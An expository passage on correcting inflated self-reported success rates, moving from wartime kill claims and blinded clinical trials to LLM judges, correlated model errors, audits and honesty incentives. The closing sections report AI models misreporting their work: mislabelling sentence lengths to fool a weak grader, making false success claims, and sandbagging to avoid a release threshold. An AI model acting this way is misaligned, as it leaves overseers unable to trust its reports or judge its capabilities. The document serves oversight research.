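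NATO's analysts counted a strike reported by a pilot only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, before-and-after photographs, or an intelligence report. Of the strikes they accepted, 45% had support from two or more additional sources. The magazine adds that another 60 tanks were "probably" hit. These appear to be the 60 that The Independent listed as impossible to confirm, so they add little to NATO's case.

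Phil Haun, an American pilot who had directed and carried out strikes in Kosovo, returned in 2010 to six of the places he had attacked. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes a strike in which he had reported hitting a self-propelled gun. Two local brothers confirmed the hit, and one said the gun had burned to the ground. Serbian troops or the NATO-led peacekeeping force had towed away other damaged vehicles, which would explain some missing wrecks. NATO's own forces could have avoided this problem by recording each wreck before they moved it.

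Haun calls his evidence anecdotal and biased. He was checking his own claims, the brothers had fought against the Serbs, and he chose places near main roads. Witnesses supported his report where he had seen the target clearly, but not in the one case where he had inferred what was there from clues such as vehicle tracks leading to a barn.

### The case against NATO's count

The ground team's findings make it doubtful that large numbers of wrecks were removed. Nardulli and colleagues report that the team visited almost every site named in the pilots' reports and found no drag marks from damaged vehicles. Nearly all the wrecks it found were on or near roads. It also searched the area around Mount Pastrik, where a B-52 had supposedly destroyed many vehicles, and found neither wrecks nor fragments.

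Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms-control agreement also give little support to the idea that NATO destroyed most of the 67 other vehicles. They show only a slight fall in the country's total equipment during the year of the war, which is consistent with many of those vehicles having been damaged and then repaired. However, the Yugoslav government made the declarations itself, and purchases or transfers could have hidden some losses.

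NATO's rule for confirming a strike was weaker than it sounds. The second source could be an interview with a forward air controller, often another airman who had watched the same attack from above. Two airmen could easily mistake the same decoy for a tank. A "successful strike" also meant only that an aircraft had delivered its weapon on what appeared to be a valid target, not necessarily that the target was beyond repair.

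The Serbian count is not neutral either, since each side had a reason to exaggerate the other's losses and minimise its own. The general who said his army had lost 13 tanks also claimed it had shot down 47 NATO aircraft and four helicopters, but NATO lost only two aircraft to enemy fire.

Nardulli and colleagues conclude that the extent of the damage is uncertain but that the strikes probably destroyed few vehicles outright. The count of wrecks is best read as a minimum because wrecks can disappear, which means the true-pass rate may be low. The false-pass rate is also low, since a wreck is strong evidence that a vehicle was destroyed. An assessor who arrived a month earlier might have found more wrecks, and one who examined vehicles during the war might have determined which were damaged.

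Haun raises a different objection to all these counts. The threat of air attack may have made Serbian forces hide their tanks, which would keep the number destroyed low even if the bombing had limited what those forces could do. The threat did not stop them from driving Kosovo Albanians from their homes, often using confiscated cars. Even an accurate count of destroyed tanks would not have measured these expulsions, which were the most important outcome.

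### Ships too small for the record

Rules about what to count can also leave successes out of the evidence. After the Second World War, the American Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee worked out which Japanese ships had been sunk and by whom. It excluded merchant ships of less than 500 tons, so it did not confirm a submarine captain's truthful report of sinking a small coastal freighter.

Suppose captains claimed 100 sinkings and 60 were real, but 12 of those 60 were merchant ships below the committee's size limit. The committee would confirm 48, so the inflation ratio would appear to be about 2.1 when it was really about 1.7.

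If the record omits small ships, researchers can remove claims for them too, but only by relying on the captains' estimates of size. If a captain sank a 400-ton ship and took it for a 2,000-ton one, his claim would stay in the comparison while the ship remained outside the record, and a real sinking would be counted as false. To avoid this, researchers have to match individual attacks with records that include small ships, and count a wrong size as an error of description instead of a false sinking.

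## Separate judges and the errors they share

Measuring a result directly is often impossible or too expensive, but someone other than the actor can still judge the available evidence. A separate judge has no work of its own to defend, but it may share blind spots with the actor or with another judge. If it does, its approval adds little evidence that the actor succeeded.

### The same patients, scored twice

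Clinical trials provide the cleanest evidence about separate judges. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a control group, and an assessor then judges each patient's outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. *Blinding* the assessor means hiding which group each patient was in, so that hopes for the treatment can't bias the judgment of doubtful cases in its favour.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked for trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. They obtained results from 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes called for personal judgment, such as how severe a patient's angina was.

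| | Failures recorded by blinded assessors | Failures recorded by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control patients | 686 | 563 | −18% |

The unblinded assessors were more lenient with both groups, but especially with the treated patients, which made the treatments look better.

The researchers measured this with the odds ratio, which is the treated group's odds of failure (failures divided by successes) divided by the control group's. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', an exaggeration of 36%. If blinded assessors recorded 40 failures among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 control patients, their odds ratio would be 0.67. Multiplying by 0.64 gives 0.43, which is what unblinded assessors would get if they recorded 30 failures in the treated group and still 50 in the control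 group. The treatment would then appear to reduce the failure rate by 20 percentage points instead of 10.

Changing the verdicts on a median of 3% of a trial's patients would have removed the exaggeration. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two kinds of assessor agreed about a median of 78% of patients, so most of their disagreements must have cancelled out. High agreement between judges therefore doesn't rule out a bias large enough to change a trial's conclusion.

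The average is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 57%, and the unblinded assessors were more optimistic in only 15 of the 21 trials. The assessors also sometimes differed in more than blinding. For example, one might examine a wound while the other saw a photograph of it. The researchers found no clear sign that such differences explained the result.

Some later analyses found less exaggeration. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies that compared trials with blinded assessors to trials without them, and found almost no difference (a ratio of 1.01). But those studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, which leave little room for bias, and trials that use blinding may differ from the rest in many other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* covered more trials and concluded that unblinded assessment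 may exaggerate benefits. The certainty of its evidence was low for comparisons between trials and moderate for comparisons within trials. The within-trial evidence deserves more weight because blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that the exaggeration in earlier reviews ranged from 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

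Blinding works on people because it hides the information that would sway them. But language models still prefer their own answers when researchers hide which model wrote them, so developers often use a different model as the judge. How much that helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

### When two judges must both approve

Suppose that work passes only if two judges approve it, and that each judge alone passes a share F of failures. If their errors are independent, a failure passes both with probability F². Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges always pass the same failures. Then

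probability that a failure passes both = F² + rF(1 − F)

The formula holds if the second judge copies the first judge's verdict on a share r of the failures and judges the rest independently. The copied verdicts contribute rF to the probability that both judges pass a failure, and the independent ones contribute (1 − r)F². If F is 40%, that probability is 16% when the errors are independent and 28% when r is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the second judge's reduction of the false-pass rate, from 24 percentage points to 12.

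Requiring two approvals also rejects more good work. The table assumes that both judges have the submarine captains' true-pass rate of 94% and false-pass rate of 40%, that 43% of attempts succeed, and that r is the same for successes and failures.

| Correlation (r) | Failures that pass both | Successes that pass both | Inflation ratio | Share of joint approvals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
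| 0 | 16% | 88% | 1.1 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 90% | 1.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 91% | 1.3 | 29% |
| 1 | 40% | 94% | 1.5 | 36% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for judges with different false-pass rates, F₁ and F₂:

F₁F₂ + r√(F₁(1 − F₁)F₂(1 − F₂))

If two judges must both accept a claim of success, the share of failures they let through can't exceed the smaller of their individual error rates. If one judge passes 10% of failures and the other passes 5%, both will pass 0.5% of failures if their errors are independent, and 5% if every failure the stricter judge passes is also passed by the other.

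Independent judges are still unreliable if each one barely distinguishes good work from bad. If two reviewers each pass 90% of correct programs and 80% of faulty ones, and their errors are independent, they will jointly pass 81% of the correct programs and 64% of the faulty ones.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

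This matters when a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose an actor gets 100 questions wrong, and the judge gets 50 of those wrong too. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, the judge will pass 30 of the actor's 100 failures. If they chose their wrong answers at random, it would pass about 17. The judge also rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones.

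Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for how often accurate models would agree by chance.

There is less evidence about the newest models, but it also suggests that models share errors. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each worked through 280 chains of 20 programming requests. On the first attempt, all ten failed the same 16% of chains and all ten completed another 16%. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. Stronger models completed more of the requests that weaker ones failed, but did not fail on different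 requests.

The models made these mistakes while doing the work, not while judging it, and some chains were probably harder than others. But for someone relying on a second model, shared difficulty is as harmful as any other cause of correlated errors, because both models fail where a check matters most.

Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, so the events themselves cause part of any such correlation. This affects human forecasters too, but the human figures come from other research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

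### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors can also make a judge favour particular models. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

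A judge from a strong family of models may prefer that family's answers because they are better. To separate this from favouritism, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Models from four families judged pairs of answers in both orders, and no model judged its own answers. The table shows the average share of the vote that each family's answers received.

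| Family | From the judge in the same family | From the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The proper comparison shows equal favouritism by Qwen and Yi. A simpler one, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, misleadingly puts Qwen's favouritism at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

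Familiar wording seems to explain much of the family effect. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. When the researchers allowed for this, their estimate of the effect fell by 61%, which fits Wataoka and colleagues' explanation of self-preference. The judges also chose a different winner in 55% of cases when the order of the answers changed.

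In *Play Favorites (2025)*, GPT and Claude judges favored models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability? (2026)* used newer judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, to score agents' explanations of how parts of language models work. On one measure, each judge scored its own family 5 or 6 points higher (out of 100) than the other judge did. On the other measure, the GPT judge scored GPT-5.4's descriptions 10 points lower than the Gemini judge did. The researchers used the lower of the two scores for each example, so neither judge could raise a result alone.

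### Judges that helped train the actor

A judge can favour a model from another company if that model was trained on the judge's writing. Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a smaller one, then use the same model to evaluate the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Preference Leakage*.

Researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5, using the same 30,000 prompts. GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the two copies' answers to new questions. The researchers' leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's support for its own "student" exceeds the average support that student received from both judges. If each judge awarded 62% of the wins to its own student, the average support would be 50% and the score would be 24%. The actual average score was 23.6%.

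They then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students. It was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the judge had only chosen between pairs of answers for the student's training instead of writing them.

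The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' work, so the favouritism doesn't seem to require recognition. But a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had learned distinctive patterns. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

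Most developers don't disclose their training data, so someone choosing a judge may be unable to find out about such a connection. People's verdicts on a sample of answers can help correct the judge's bias. Li and colleagues used such verdicts to adjust a judge's scores, which lowered their measure of its bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the judge's prompt did not help.

### A stronger judge or a more different one

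The most capable judge may share the actor's blind spots, so choosing a judge with different ones may mean accepting less capability. The two-judge formula shows how to compare the options. Suppose the first judge passes 30% of failures. A strong second judge passes 20%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's. Together they pass about 15% of failures. A weaker second judge that passes 35%, but has a correlation of only 0.1, would lower the joint rate to about 13%, making it the better choice. If the weaker judge passed 50% of failures at the same correlation, the joint rate would be about 17%, and the strong judge would be better.

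In practice, choosing a judge from another model family may not make its errors much less correlated with the actor's. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on claims known to be true or false. They trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, this share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than checking who made the models.

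By the formula, a drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 offsets only a modest loss of accuracy in the second judge. If the first judge passes 30% of failures, a second judge that passes about 25% with the lower correlation does as well as one that passes 20% with the higher correlation.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more favourable result for using a different model, in experiments with planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors in work that Claude had written. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. A developer who accepts work only when neither reviewer finds a fault would then miss about 43% of the errors instead of 57%.

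The second model's ability may explain some of that gain. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. A review by the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than one by Claude itself. The records of the Claude reviews were also incomplete, and Song excluded one run of doubtful origin.

The best model to pair with a judge can depend on the kind of mistake. *Chain-of-Models (2026)* tested judges with four kinds of misleading cue, including appeals to authority. Adding a second model from the same family raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy under these appeals from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o was a better partner for three of the four kinds of cue, but no outside model was best for all four.

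Different knowledge can also help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues used small models to label training examples for larger ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their supervisors' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where the supervisor's mistakes differed from their own. But the researchers had first trained the supervisors on the correct answers for each task, which made them more accurate on average than the larger models were at the start. The study therefore doesn't show that a judge can supervise an actor that knows more than it does.

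### What a panel of judges adds

A panel uses several judges and usually decides by majority vote. If each judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a large enough panel is almost always right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far real panels fall short of this. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items from each of four collections. In three collections, the judges reasoned about short texts, and the verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses.

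| Collection | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average error correlation r, it is

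effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On MNLI, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and five were already equivalent to about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation, r, could not raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. Using only the best judge from each family did not help, and asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

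Some of the shared "errors" on MNLI may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.7 effective votes, and the figure was 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

A panel can still help someone who doesn't know which judge is best. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and the panel beat that by 4.5 percentage points. This helps reconcile Kohli's results with a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues that favoured panels, because, according to Kohli, that study compared panels with the average judge, not the best one. A developer with enough known correct answers to identify the best judge may do better using that judge alone.

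Disagreement within a panel also helps show which verdicts are more likely to be wrong. On MNLI, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the rest, so a developer could send the disputed items to a person. But 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected from independent judges, and a person who checked only disputed items would never see those errors.

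Gorbett and colleagues exposed some of these hidden errors without an answer key. They asked each judge separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. Those six contradictions prove that the judges share at least six errors. In the other four pairs, at least one judge accepts only the false claim, so the test can't count them as shared errors. For the models' own yes-or-no verdicts, adjusted for their tendency to say yes, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the collection of claims.

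## Correcting self-reports by spot checks and rewards for admitting failure

Checking every claim against outside evidence, or giving each one to a second judge, may take more effort than the answer justifies. It takes less work to keep the actor's own reports and check only some of them. The checks show how much to correct the total, and they can also remove the incentive to make false claims.

### Working back to the true rate

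The formula R = pT + (1 − p)F gives the reported success rate when the true rate p is known. Solving it for p gives the correction:

p = (R − F) / (T − F)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. The torpedo captains' figures (R = 62.9%, T = 93.6%, F = 40.0%) give

p = (0.629 − 0.400) / (0.936 − 0.400) = 0.43

which is the true rate. The calculation is circular, because Alden had to establish the result of every attack before anyone could work out T and F. The formula saves work only when someone checks part of the claims and applies the resulting T and F to the rest, or to later ones.

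Suppose a navy does this and F then rises to 50% without anyone noticing, perhaps because more torpedoes explode too early. The attacks succeed as often as before, but the reported rate rises from 62.9% to 68.6%, an increase of less than six percentage points. With the old F, the formula gives (0.686 − 0.400) / 0.536, or about 53%. The corrected estimate has risen by more than ten points, because dividing by T − F enlarges the error.

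This problem gets worse as T − F shrinks. For the ten code reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, T was at most 15 points higher than F, so an error of one point in the reported rate would shift the corrected rate by almost seven points. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the captains had claimed success in only 35% of their attacks, the formula would give a success rate of −9%, a sign that the old T and F no longer applied.

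### What a random audit can measure

Suppose a model judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers, and people then check a random 200 of the 10,000. They find 100 correct answers, of which the judge passed 90, and 100 wrong ones, of which it passed 30. The judge therefore passes an estimated 90% of correct answers (T) and 30% of wrong ones (F). Because the estimate of F is based on only 100 wrong answers, it has a margin of error of about nine points.

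The same audit supports a simpler correction, called *prediction-powered inference*. The judge passed 120 of the 200 answers and people passed 100, so the judge overstated the success rate by ten points. Subtracting this from 60% gives 50%. A tuned version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are a poor guide to the human ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference gives more precise results than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Their formulas give these margins for the example:

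| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 human verdicts alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen estimator | 50% | ±9.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.1 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±5.5 points |

In this case the Rogan–Gladen estimator is worse than ignoring the judge. The tuned method is about as precise as 315 human verdicts, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add about as much information as 115 more human ones.

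Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimator beats human verdicts alone. Their formula requires a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers to be right at least 85% of the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier collection.

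One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is that it still works if the audited answers were correct more or less often than the rest, provided that T and F are the same for both groups. Prediction-powered inference generally fails in that case. Auditing a fresh random sample of the answers under assessment avoids the problem for either method.

People often check the cases that look most doubtful rather than a representative sample, which can make an assessor look much worse than it is. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 67% of an automatic rater's positive verdicts under one condition were correct in a sample of hard cases, compared with 96% in a representative sample. The 96% figure is based on only 24 verdicts.

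An auditor can check suspicious claims more often and still estimate the overall share of false claims, if the claims are picked at random with known odds. For example, from 900 ordinary claims and 100 suspicious ones, the auditor checks a tenth of the ordinary claims and finds nine false, then checks half of the suspicious ones and finds 20 false. Each false claim found represents ten among the ordinary claims and two among the suspicious ones, so the estimate is 90 + 40 = 130 false claims, or 13%. Dividing the 29 false claims found by the 140 checked would give 21%.

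Stopping an audit as soon as the result looks clear also causes errors. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 audits and recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each of up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed for repeated checking achieved this in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

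### Judges whose error rates change with the work

The unnoticed rise in F has a close parallel in software. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three model judges assess patches from 35 versions of a programming agent and compared their verdicts with test results. The same judges accepted more of the failed patches when a more capable agent had written them. They saw only the patches, so confident closing messages can't explain this. Perhaps a strong agent's failures look more like correct solutions.

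Li then compared successive versions, as a developer does when deciding whether to release an upgrade. With the judges' uncorrected verdicts, the average error in the difference between two versions was 3.8 percentage points. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's T and F raised the error to 19.5 points. Some of the increase is noise, because dividing by a small T − F makes any estimate less stable. The evidence is also observational, and the tests used to decide which patches had failed are sometimes wrong.

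A correction can make a wrong comparison worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, using the same T and F for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. But the judge's T − F differed between the models, at about 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but made its lead about three times too large.

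Some agents' work is also harder to judge than others'. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that works in many small steps would therefore get too little credit. In their own partly simulated comparison of four agents, a correction based on average error rates misstated one agent's success rate by 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions. Random human audits of the agents' own runs kept the average error below 0.3 percentage points.

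Some developers monitor a judge by having it score the same human-labelled examples repeatedly. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses such examples to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it assesses. Li points out that these examples can't reveal errors the judge makes only on a new agent's work, because they include none of that work.

### Discounted tank claims in the Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, American commands applied fixed discounts to pilots' claims. The ground offensive was to begin once air attacks had halved the Iraqi army's combat power, measured in tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery. *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations* (Frostic, 1994), a study for the US Air Force, explains that Army and Marine headquarters had to keep the count, although the Air Force controlled most of the means of checking it.

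The Army eventually settled on these rules:

| Aircraft | Share of claimed kills that counted |
|---|---|
| A-10 | one third |
| F-111F and F-15E, with laser-guided bombs | one half |
| F-16 | none |

No earlier war had tied an offensive to such a count, so the commands developed their rules as the campaign went on. They had good reason not to count every claim. Pilots usually attacked from above 10,000 feet, where a tank could look like a personnel carrier and a wreck like a working vehicle. Even in pictures of the impact, a near miss could look like a kill. The F-16s flew more sorties against the Iraqi army than any other aircraft, but they mostly dropped unguided bombs, and their video recorded the bombs' release but not their impact. Frostic gives two versions of how the Army treated kills confirmed by a ground liaison officer. In one, the Army counted them in full, and in the other,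 it applied the discounts to them too.

Intelligence agencies in Washington thought the discounted count was still too high. On 15 February the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the destruction of one Republican Guard division at two thirds of the Army's figure. Six days later the CIA told President George H. W. Bush that it could confirm only one eighth of the kills the Army claimed. By 23 February, the day before the offensive, the commands counted 1,772 of 4,922 tanks as destroyed. With personnel carriers and artillery included, their count came to 37% of Iraqi equipment overall and 48% in the Army's sector.

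Some evidence supported the pilots' claims. A-10 crews claimed 4,218 targets of all kinds, including 987 tanks. They fired 5,255 Maverick guided missiles, which hit their targets about 85% of the time in tests, so the missiles alone could have produced that many hits. After the war, survey teams in Kuwait reported that Mavericks had destroyed the armoured vehicles they hit. The count also left out whatever the F-16s destroyed. As with the wrecks in Kosovo, a count of confirmed kills may miss many real ones, so a claim that the CIA couldn't validate was not necessarily false.

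But a hit on a vehicle does not always mean one fewer working tank. Some crews fired at empty emplacements by mistake. For *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), the US General Accounting Office interviewed more than 100 pilots, who described being unable to tell a tank from a truck or whether it was already destroyed. The office also found that many postwar claims about weapons by the Defense Department and manufacturers were overstated or impossible to verify, although its investigation concentrated on strategic targets, not tanks in the field.

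The postwar evidence therefore supports the pilots on what their missiles could do and the sceptics on how often pilots misjudged the target. It doesn't show that one third and one half were the right fractions, and neither does the speed of the ground offensive, which took less than four days instead of the planned two weeks. Perhaps half of the Iraqi troops had deserted by then, which a count of tanks doesn't measure.

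A fixed discount is also unreliable because the share of claims that are true changes with the success rate. About 64% of the torpedo captains' success claims were true. If only 5% of their attacks had succeeded, they would still have claimed success in about 43%, and counting 64% of those claims would have put the success rate at 27%. In Kuwait, wrecks accumulated as the campaign went on, so pilots probably hit more vehicles that were already destroyed. A fraction that was right in early February could have been too high three weeks later.

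### When spot checks deter false claims

An actor who expects a check may report more carefully. Suppose that a false claim gains g if nobody checks it and costs k if an auditor catches it, while admitting failure gains and costs nothing. If the auditor checks a share a of claims and always detects a false one, the average gain from a false claim is

(1 − a)g − ak

This is negative, and honesty pays, once a exceeds g/(g + k).

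Suppose an AI agent in training earns one point for claiming to have read every file, but loses four points instead if a check of its transcript shows that it didn't. False claims break even on average when the developer checks 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of all claims. If the developer checks 10%, a false claim gains half a point on average. At 25%, it loses a quarter of a point. Raising the penalty to 19 points would lower the break-even rate to 5%, so a developer can replace many of the checks with a larger penalty.

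Auditors make mistakes too. If the auditor in this example missed 40% of the false claims it checked, the threshold would rise from 20% to 33%. If it caught fewer than one in five, even checking every claim would not make honesty the better choice. The auditor must also be willing to report what it finds, which is why researchers in Gujarat tested the effect of assigning auditors at random.

Checks discourage outright lies more than they discourage doubtful claims. With 25% of claims checked and a penalty of four points, the agent still gains on average by claiming any success it considers more than 20% likely. If the developer checked every claim, the agent would have to be more than 80% sure to gain by claiming success. Overconfidence weakens the deterrent further. Agents as overconfident as those in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment would keep making false claims because they would expect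 most of their claims to pass.

If training neither rewards nor penalises admitting failure, whether a model does so may depend on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on puzzles that ask for a target number made from four given numbers, and rewarded it only for solving them. Before this training, the model admitted about two thirds of its failures. They repeated the training 20 times, and the resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The average admission rate hardly changed, so the training made admissions unpredictable without consistently discouraging them.

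In one test, the researchers resumed training ten times from the same saved state, varying only the random choices. The resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts made the results much more consistent, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles. In larger models with 7 billion parameters, performance improved slightly.

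Other rewards do favour false claims. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) proposes a way to check before training whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. It also proposes a training schedule that avoids this. Its experiments used only small models.

### A separate report rewarded for honesty

In ordinary training, a model that admits a failure may lose the reward it would have earned by hiding it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive to hide failures. After answering, the model is prompted to write a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps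 any reward it got by cheating and earns additional reward by admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. One user asked it for a letter that alternated between 12-word and 18-word sentences. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but these labels didn't match the actual lengths. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour if it had misbehaved in half the cases, and 22% if it had misbehaved in a fifth of them.

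In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might not learn to fool the second grader too. If a false denial gets past the grader half the time, honesty still earns more as long as the grader accepts a truthful admission more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can show exactly what it did wrong, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

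An experiment with a weak grader supports this. The grader was bad at counting words, and the model learned to exploit that with false labels like those in the letter, so the grader caught fewer and fewer bad answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Training helped most when the model had misbehaved, since even an untrained model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. But results seemed to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The model was told that OpenAI would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to stay below that limit.

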